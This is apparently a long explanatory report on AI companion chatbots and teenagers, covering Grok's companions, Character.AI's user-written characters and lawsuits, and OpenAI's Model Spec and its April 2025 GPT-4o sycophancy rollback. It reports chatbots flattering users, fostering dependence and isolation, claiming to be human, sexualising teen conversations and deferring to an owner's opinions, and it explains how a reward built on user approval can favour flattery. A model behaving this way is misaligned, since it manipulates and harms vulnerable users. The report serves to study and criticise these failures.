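Real friends also grow closer by spending time together and confiding in each other, but they don't reward a secret with a prize or display a score that drops when they are annoyed. Suppose a teenager tells Ani about a quarrel with a classmate. According to the guides, the teenager can earn points both for telling the story and for staying to discuss it. Closing the app to call the classmate earns nothing, though it would do more for that friendship.

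xAI has commercial reasons for these instructions. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, told Conger that companies know emotional attachment brings more engagement and market share. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, covers a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure includes more than the companions, but it suggests that xAI would lose traffic if it made its characters tamer.

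### Good Rudi, Bad Rudi and Kids Mode

*I tried Grok's new companion feature*, in Tom's Guide, describes Rudi as a smiling character in a hoodie and shorts who stands in a field and tells bedtime stories. At launch, users could switch him to a "bad" version who swore and insulted them. MediaPost reported that Bad Rudi talked about school bombings and violence against children. At the time, the App Store offered Grok to anyone over 11.

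xAI's own terms set a higher minimum age, 13, and require a parent's permission up to 17. They also warn that the service may produce suggestive dialogue, coarse language and violence. Ani and Valentine are for users who enter a birth year that makes them 18 or over. Nobody checks the year.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how these rules worked in practice. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, testers used accounts with ages from 13 to 17 on the Grok app, the Grok website and X. They tried free and paid versions, gave true and false ages in the app, and switched Kids Mode on and off. They avoided tricks that most teenagers would not know.

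In the app, users who admitted to being under 18 got only the default chat, a story mode, a trivia game and one companion, Good Rudi, while those who lied got everything. The website did not ask for an age, and Grok did not adjust when testers mentioned teachers, parents or homework. Parents had no tools to see or limit what their children did.

Kids Mode failed even for testers who had told the truth about their age. With the age set to 14, Grok told a joke mocking fat people and used language that made light of sexual assault. In long conversations, Good Rudi eventually used the adult companions' voices and produced sexual content. He also took part in simulated relationships.

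A model can drift during a long chat because its original instructions become a small part of the text it processes, and it increasingly follows the pattern of recent messages. That could explain the change in what Good Rudi said, but it explains the change of voice less well, since an app normally sets a character's voice separately from the words. xAI's software may have been mixing up the settings of different companions, though the tests cannot confirm this. A parent who listened to only the first ten minutes would have heard a panda telling a story and missed the change.

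The testers also found that Grok's companions were possessive, compared themselves with users' real friends and claimed to think about users who were away. When a teen account shared worrying feelings, one companion replied "We'll find the colors together" and did not suggest talking to a parent or counsellor. Another agreed at once to talk all night. These replies resemble the relationship described in Ani's prompt, although the assessment does not trace them to particular instructions.

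The assessment does not report the number of conversations or how long Good Rudi took to fail, so it cannot show how often a child would encounter this failure. It does show that the protected version could fail without a deliberate attack. Robbie Torney, head of AI assessments at Common Sense Media, called Grok "among the worst we've seen" in the announcement of the results (Common Sense Media, 2026).

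xAI did not respond when The New York Times asked about the companions and their safeguards. It did make a statement in November 2026, after Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok. Rankin quotes the company as saying that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and has no place in Grok. The statement answered allegations about images and did not deal with the companions.

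Days after the companions appeared, Musk announced Baby Grok, a separate app "dedicated to kid-friendly content" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk announces Baby Grok AI chatbot designed specifically for children's learning*). The announcement included no demonstration or launch date (Marine, 2026, *Baby Grok Is Not Just a Kid-Friendly Chatbot*), and xAI does not appear to have released the app.

### When Grok looked up Musk's opinions

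Days before Ani's launch, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's visible reasoning showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes another example, in which the reasoning included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

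The copy of the system prompt that Willison obtained from Grok did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model had inferred whose opinion counted from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them.

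Ani's jealousy came from written instructions, but Grok could pass on its owner's views without being instructed to promote them. The wording of the question mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. People seldom talk to a friend that way. A teenager asks a companion "what do you think?", the same form of question that led Grok to look up its owner's views.

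xAI fixed the problem by adding a line to the prompt. It says that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The line leaves the trained model as it was, and a persona with a separate prompt would need it as well.

### What the published prompts left out

Outsiders could read that new line because xAI published some of its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, had earlier said the company did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asked of Grok. xAI describes the collection as the prompts for its chat assistant and the @grok account on X, without mentioning the companions. The public learned of Ani's instructions from an X account and an exposed website instead.

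The collection was also incomplete for the products it did cover. On 8 July 2025 the @grok account began posting antisemitic remarks. xAI later blamed several instructions, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI updated the collection by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the updates.

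Another instruction that xAI blamed told Grok to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, such lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make its replies engaging. Six days later, xAI launched companions whose appeal depended on being humanlike and engaging.

Even a complete set of prompts would have left out the rules for the affection score and whatever in Grok 4's training led it to defer to Musk. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt alone could explain the antisemitic posts, because similar changes did not push other companies' models that far. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its user-facing chat systems, which suggests he no longer counted xAI.

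## Character.AI: characters written by users on a company's model

xAI wrote Ani's instructions, so a parent who objects to her jealousy knows which company to blame. On Character.AI, users write most of the characters and the company supplies everything underneath. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. It built its own language models and runs the app, which makes it both developer and operator. By 2025 users had created 18 million chatbots there, according to Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, a study of discussions on the service's Reddit forum.

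### How a character gets its words

To make a character, a user enters a name, a description and a definition, then keeps the character private or shares it. Users can also invent an identity for themselves, which affects how characters respond to them. Ma and colleagues call users both performers and directors, because they play a part in the scene and also shape the other character.

Suppose a 15-year-old publishes a character defined as "Jun, your loyal best friend. Protective, sarcastic, hates people who hurt you." Another teenager opens a chat with Jun and writes that a friend has ignored her all week. The definition doesn't cover quarrels, so the reply depends on how the model portrays a protective friend. Jun might help her write a message to the friend, or might insult the friend. Both replies fit the definition. The company's filter then blocks the reply or lets it through, and the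 girl's answer becomes part of the text that shapes Jun's next reply.

The company also influences which characters she finds. Ma and colleagues describe a "Featured" tab, categories such as "Fantasy", and a search page that highlights trending characters. A trending list presumably favours characters that are already popular, so a definition one teenager wrote for fun can reach a very large audience.

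Both the user who wrote Jun and the company shaped the reply the girl reads. That user never saw her message, and nobody at the company chose the words of the reply. The 2025 *Order* of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in a lawsuit against the company, repeats the plaintiff's allegation that custom characters "rely primarily" on the company's programming and training data. It also notes that the exact influence of the user's text is uncertain.

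### What Common Sense Media tested

In April 2025 Common Sense Media published a risk assessment of Character.AI, with guidance from specialists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab for mental health. Testers created accounts modelled on users of various ages, including 14 and 17, and talked to characters by text and voice. They looked for sexual content, abuse, manipulation and encouragement of violence or self-harm. The organisation rated the overall risk "unacceptable" and advised that nobody under 18 use the service.

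The filters on teenagers' accounts blocked many of the testers' text requests, but some testers found no sign of those filters in voice mode, where characters engaged in explicit sexual roleplay with an account modelled on a 14-year-old. One character refused in text to explain how to make an incendiary weapon, then explained it aloud. The character was the same in both modes, so the difference almost certainly came from the company's software.

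Characters often told testers that they were not human, but on every test account, characters claimed to be real in several conversations. A notice under each chat warned that the character was AI, but testers soon stopped noticing it. One character questioned whether a user modelled on a 17-year-old really cared about it. When a tester described mistreatment by a father, another character threatened "extreme measures" against the father. The assessment compares this reply to what a friend or partner might say, and points out that the reply could encourage a young person to do something dangerous.

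Characters could also give useful guidance on being a good friend or resisting peer pressure, and they corrected false claims about vaccines. As with the organisation's tests of Meta AI and Grok, the results don't show how common the failures are.

The company had already responded to criticism with extra filters for teenagers and a weekly report telling parents how long their child spent on the service and which characters the child used most. It had also promised to consult online safety groups. Common Sense Media welcomed these steps but thought them inadequate, partly because the service still relied on whatever age a user typed in.

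### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. When defendants ask a US court to dismiss a case early, the judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. The facts in the May 2025 order are therefore Garcia's allegations, which no trial tested.

According to that account, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. A character based on Daenerys Targaryen asked him to "stay loyal to me" and not to take a romantic interest in other women. Within a couple of months he was addicted to the app. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him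 to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbots and blamed social media. He exchanged affectionate messages with the Daenerys character shortly before his death.

The character's demand for loyalty resembles the possessiveness in Ani's prompt, but its source is much harder to identify. A user may have written it into the definition. The model may also have produced it because lovers in fiction often talk that way, or because Sewell's own messages had set up a romance. The order does not reproduce the definition, so the source cannot be determined from it.

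### The design-defect theory and the free-speech defence

Garcia's lawyers treated the app as a defective product. They objected to some of what the characters said and to the company's design, which did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, and made characters imitate people. For example, the app showed moving dots as if someone were typing. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

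The defendants replied that the chatbots' output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive. They compared the characters to those in video games, which US courts protect as expression. They also argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply.

Judge Anne Conway accepted part of the speech defence, ruling that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for customers barred by state law from buying. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had listed similar media without explaining why the similarity mattered. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI tool. A character definition might count as such a choice, since a person wrote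 it, but Conway considered users only as an audience.

Conway allowed Garcia's product liability claims over defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a declaration of love may be a line of fiction, the result of tuning, or both.

Most of the case went ahead, including the claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She did not decide whether the founders could be sued in a Florida court or whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

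Character Technologies told Courthouse News that the court was not ready to rule on all its arguments and that it would keep defending the case. It also pointed to safety measures such as directing users to a crisis line when they typed certain phrases. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases end.

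FIRE, a US free-speech group, thought Conway had made a serious mistake. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that if AI output has no constitutional protection, the government could control both the information people receive and "what expressions users may create using AI". The objection about users' expression is particularly strong for Character.AI, where teenagers wrote their own characters and stories. It is weaker against an age check or a reporting button, which don't change the stories.

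### Google's alleged role

Google became part of the case because Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, while working there. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men then left to start their company. Google later supplied the computing power to run Character.AI. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehire the founders.

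Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first was that Google made a defective component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". This theory would have failed if the start-up had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The second was that Google knowingly helped distribute a dangerous product, based on internal research into the risks of its models. Futurism reported that Google denied creating, designing or managing the app.

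Garcia claimed that some of the characters' behaviour came from a second company that users could not see, but she never had to prove it.

### What the settlement left open

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed on a "mediated settlement in principle" (AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026)). The agreement covered lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* lists Character.AI, both its founders and Google as parties to the settlement in Garcia's case. The court dismissed that case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The parties did not disclose the terms (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI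 Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*).

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective or contributed to Sewell's death, and no higher court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. A trial might also have revealed the Daenerys character's definition and the company's tuning records, which together could have shown where the character's demand for loyalty came from.

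### Did courts reject Section 230 for chatbots?

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida never mentions Section 230 in its 49-page order in Garcia's case and describes no argument based on it. Five months after the order, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether the law covers AI-generated content. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, states that "Courts rejected Section 230 for chatbots", which is wrong for Garcia's case.

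A court did rule in March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, but the case concerned advertisements made with Meta's AI tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that Section 230 may no longer protect platforms in such cases if other courts also treat the ads as the platforms' own creations. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the law to generative AI, at least when defendants seek early dismissal. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, sees a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims and "not a wholesale retreat from Section 230". Courts are moving in the direction Stan describes but have not gone as far.

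User-written characters would make a good test of the law, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post but not for information it helped to create. Character Technologies could argue that the user defined the character. A plaintiff would answer that the user wrote a few lines about Jun and the company's model wrote every reply.

### What the company chose

The argument that user authorship relieves the company of responsibility has some force. Nobody can carefully read 18 million character definitions, and a user who asks for a cruel villain should probably get one. If a user had written that a character must demand loyalty, that user would share responsibility for the demand. But the user might be 15 and have no idea who would later talk to the character.

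Character.AI, not its users, chose the training data, the tuning and the filters, and decided to release voice mode with weaker protection than text. The company also decided how to check ages, where to put the warning, which characters to feature and whether to show typing dots, and it set the $9.99 monthly price for faster replies and exclusive content. Common Sense Media calls the company a "third actor" in every chat, with a financial interest in the user coming back. The company could also remove characters, and had taken down several modelled on dictators, but the testers easily found similar ones.

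It is not always clear whether a feature comes from the company or a user. Garcia's complaint mentions characters that stutter or write "Uhm". The company may have trained the model to do this, a user may have asked for it, or the model may have learned it from fiction. Even so, a parent could reasonably hold the company responsible for behaviour that appears across many unrelated characters, because they all run on its software. One example is characters claiming to be real, which every test account encountered.

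### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them by 25 November. The decision applied to every character, whoever had written it, which shows how much control the company had kept.

The company offered Stories, a form of interactive fiction, in place of chat. The user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. A teenager can still enjoy a favourite character this way, but the format is poorly suited to confiding in that character about a bad week at school.

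The company also stopped relying only on the age a user entered. Deniz Demir, its head of safety engineering, told Axios that it moves anyone it suspects of being under 18 to the restricted version until they verify their age through Persona, an outside company. An adult mistaken for a minor therefore has to prove their age. The company also tries to detect teenagers who open new accounts as adults, but a 15-year-old whom the software takes for an adult can still chat freely.

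On the Reddit forum, some teenagers were angry or sad at losing characters they had talked to for months, while others admitted to some relief because they had struggled to stop. These posts come from people attached enough to the service to write about it, so they are weak evidence of how teenagers who simply moved on felt. Some of the sadness was probably over characters the teenagers had written themselves and could no longer talk to.

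Character.AI still faced legal trouble after the restriction. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged self-harm and disordered eating in conversations from 2025, some of them with children. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and notes that the company had added safety measures since those conversations.

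### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its filing, the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*). Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

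On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the brand, app and models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a "mystery company". Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

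According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine protective conditions in any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's draft contract in November contained none of them. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators were still pushing back before the hearing.

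The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with complaints about past conduct may have little recourse against the new owner. That owner will also be able to retune or replace the model, so an adult who wrote a character years ago could find that it has the same name and definition but talks quite differently.

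## ChatGPT: published principles and training on user approval

Parents could read Meta's rules and Ani's instructions only because someone had leaked or exposed them. OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in a document called the Model Spec, so outsiders can compare how the company wants its models to behave with how they do behave. The two clearly differed in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, caused it to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans, although the Spec already discouraged flattery.

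### Who can change what under the Model Spec

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes the Spec and trains its models to respect its limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), operators direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the operator.

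OpenAI gives each rule and instruction one of five levels of authority to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. "Developer" here means the operator, so a companion company's system prompt has Developer authority. The System level above it belongs to OpenAI. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A guideline is a weak default that the model can drop when the context suggests the user wants something else.

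OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, illustrates the order with two requests. The safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the rule against abuse, because that rule has less authority than the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by a writer on AI, reports that the October revision kept this order.

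An operator can change most of a persona. It can give the model a name and a life story, make it shy or sarcastic, and confine it to one subject. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that operators can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a firm limit that bears directly on friendship, a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It covers users who see the model as a companion, and discourages language that could isolate them or make them rely on it emotionally, with examples on closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Given the invented system prompt that told a chatbot to be a 12-year-old's closest friend and make her feel that nobody else understood her, an OpenAI model could take on the friendly manner but should ignore the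 instruction to set itself above her friends. The rule is harder to apply to the prompt that only said to keep the conversation going and end with a question, because a question is not isolating in itself. A model could follow that prompt exactly without clearly breaking the rule.

The October 2026 revision also removed most of the guidance on style, including passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. The objection has some weight for companions. Operators could always change a chatbot's tone, but if they give no instructions about kindness, how the chatbot treats a child depends on the model's defaults.

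### How Anthropic's constitution compares

In January 2026, Anthropic published its own behaviour document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. The document also ranks Anthropic, operators and users in roughly that order of trust, though less strictly than OpenAI does. Claude is supposed to treat an operator's instructions much as a new employee treats a manager's, following them without an explanation if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Operators get less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do.

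Operators can give Claude another name and personality and limit what it talks about, but they cannot turn it against its users. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions or inventing urgency, and it should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under that rule, a companion built on Claude could not claim to be real, as Character.AI's characters did, unless the user had set up the pretence.

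Anthropic deals with engagement more directly. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping the person find support elsewhere. This is similar to the instruction in the invented system prompt to help a child look after her friendships.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, because anyone can send a model a lonely teenager's message and check whether the reply discourages other friendships. A character description may work better in cases no rule anticipates, but fair-minded testers could disagree about whether a reply was good for the user.

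### The rules for teenagers

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, ChatGPT should treat teenagers with respect, but refuse to join in violent or sexualised immersive roleplay or to help them hide harm from others. When a risk seems credible, it should act early, suggest something safer and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. It should also make clear that AI cannot replace care from people.

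These principles are in tension with the Spec's respect for users' own choices. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, such as regretting an angry email, then leave the decision to the user. The model could treat a 15-year-old about to send a furious message to a best friend the same way, and probably should. But if the message suggested that the 15-year-old was in danger, the teen principles would require the model to press for an adult's help.

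The December principles apparently gave too little guidance on relationships. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI revised the Spec again to clarify which "relational interactions" are appropriate with teenagers, and referred readers to a post on ChatGPT for Teens for its reasoning.

Anthropic has no comparable list in its constitution. It requires users of its own Claude apps to be adults, but recognises that minors may reach Claude through other companies' products. If a user shows signs of being a minor, Claude should adjust its replies, though it should not guess someone's age from thin evidence. A 14-year-old who writes in full sentences and never mentions school may therefore get replies meant for an adult. OpenAI has a similar difficulty when other companies use its models in their products, which include toys for children far too young to use ChatGPT.

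### How users' approval entered the training score

OpenAI explained the April 2025 failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed it to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training and the launch decision in much more detail.

When OpenAI tunes a model, it scores replies with several reward signals, which can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Spec or popular with users. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, and these weights shape the model's behavior as much as the signals do.

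The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people often press thumbs-up because a reply agrees with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

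OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. In the shorter one, OpenAI described the feedback as a regular part of teaching models to apply the Spec. In the longer one, it called the signal an addition. The company may have used the feedback in other ways before, for instance to choose training examples, and only now turned it into a separate score. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was interested to learn that this was the first time and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

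### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a 15-year-old writes, "I ate lunch alone again. You're the only one who gets me." The model drafts two replies.

The lunch reply is "I'm sorry, that's a miserable way to spend lunch. Is there anyone you used to sit with, even last year? We could work out what to say to them." It scores 9 out of 10 on "helps" but 5 on "user likes it", because acting on it would be uncomfortable for the teenager.

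The devoted reply is: "I do get you. They don't deserve you, and you'll always have me." It scores 3 on "helps" and 9 on "user likes it".

Let w be the share of the total that depends on the user's approval. Each reply's score is then

score = (1 − w) × helps + w × likes.

| Weight on "user likes it" (w) | Lunch reply | Devoted reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 4.2 | Lunch reply |
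| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | Lunch reply |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 7.2 | Devoted reply |

The replies and their separate scores stay the same, and the lunch reply scores much higher on "helps". But once approval counts for more than 60% of the total, training makes the devoted reply more likely.

The same arithmetic shows how several harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose w starts at 0.3 and engineers test three changes, each raising it by 0.12. Any one change alone brings w to 0.42, where the lunch reply still scores higher, 7.32 to 5.52. All three together bring w to 0.66, where the devoted reply scores higher, 6.96 to 6.36. OpenAI reported something similar about its update, whose parts "had looked beneficial individually". It did not publish its weights, and real changes may not combine by simple addition.

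Because models generalise from their training, an adult who rewards a model for praising a mediocre business plan may help produce one that praises a teenager's decision to stop speaking to a friend.

Approval is also a weak measure because users give it so early. The teenager presses the button seconds after reading the reply. If the lunch reply leads to a better week at school, that happens days later, and OpenAI may never learn of it. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that users tire of. It may not help with dependence, because a teenager who has stopped seeing friends might be satisfied with a chatbot for a year.

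### What the testers noticed and the tests missed

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Such tests use measures including thumbs-up rates, preferences between two replies and how much people use the product. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then relied on approval to judge the result, so a more flattering model would be expected to do well in the A/B test.

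OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check". None of the staff who tested this one explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were worried about changes in tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its launch process tested for neither, so the testers had no data to support their concerns. The company decided to launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

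OpenAI's safety tests did not catch the problem either. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health, but a model can tell a lonely user what they want to hear without anyone acting maliciously.

The Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout. It may have had some influence on training, since OpenAI considers agreement with the Spec when it chooses reward signals. But a published principle can stay unchanged while its influence on training falls, and nobody will find out before launch unless they test for the specific behaviour it covers. OpenAI similarly concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" without strong tests.

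### The withdrawal and what followed

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI said that flattery on this scale could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a main focus, because people had used ChatGPT for this less often a year earlier. OpenAI did not mention teenagers in either account, and it did not report how the update had affected any particular group.

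OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's personality block a release, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' judgement more weight and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These were sensible responses to the failures it had described, but OpenAI still chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether to publish the results.

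Later release notes show signs of progress and of a recurring problem. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged output. In March 2026 it reduced ChatGPT's use of "teaser-style" phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which give the user a reason to send another message. OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone and did not explain what had caused the phrasing.

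OpenAI warns in its revised Spec of October 2026 that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee. The warning closely fits the GPT-4o episode. On the day it published the revision, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update covered people on the free and cheapest paid plans and those who had not signed in, but not the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI was still correcting the same fault eighteen months after the withdrawal, and Constantin reports that the company admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

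OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change at that time for operators who used the model in their own products. A teenager who lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT could still have encountered it in another company's app.

### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The Raines allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They claim that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life.

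Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so the update cannot explain his death. His family's case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. If their account is right, the model could encourage dangerous dependence before OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal, and restoring the older version did not remove that risk.

The Raines later added an allegation that OpenAI weakened its written guidance on suicide in the year before Adam died, replacing an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to stay in them and offer support. A reasonable argument for staying is that a teenager who is refused may not turn to anyone else. But this depends on the model being good at supporting people and involving others, which the Raines say it was not. Their case therefore partly challenges the published principles, whereas the GPT-4o update was a failure to follow them.

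OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the court, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk before he began using the product. If OpenAI's count is right, the model often did what its rules required, but the reminders do not show what effect the rest of the conversations had.

### The states' suits

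On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

The states treat sycophancy as part of a commercial strategy. They allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). If Arizona proves this, ChatGPT will have done what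 the Spec's section on real-world ties was written to prevent.

The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better read as one set of allegations than as eight separate investigations. Florida had already sued over similar concerns in June. Oregon sued in November over alleged child safety failures (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

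OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update gives some support to the claim that it put user approval first. The company had discussed sycophancy beforehand, heard doubts from its own testers and launched the model because users liked it. But it withdrew the model within days, although the test users had liked it, and then published its mistakes. A company trying to make users dependent would have had little reason to do either. The states may not need to prove that OpenAI intended this dependence, because their main charge concerns what it told the public about safety. The Spec could even count against the company on that charge, if a court treats its principles as promises to parents.

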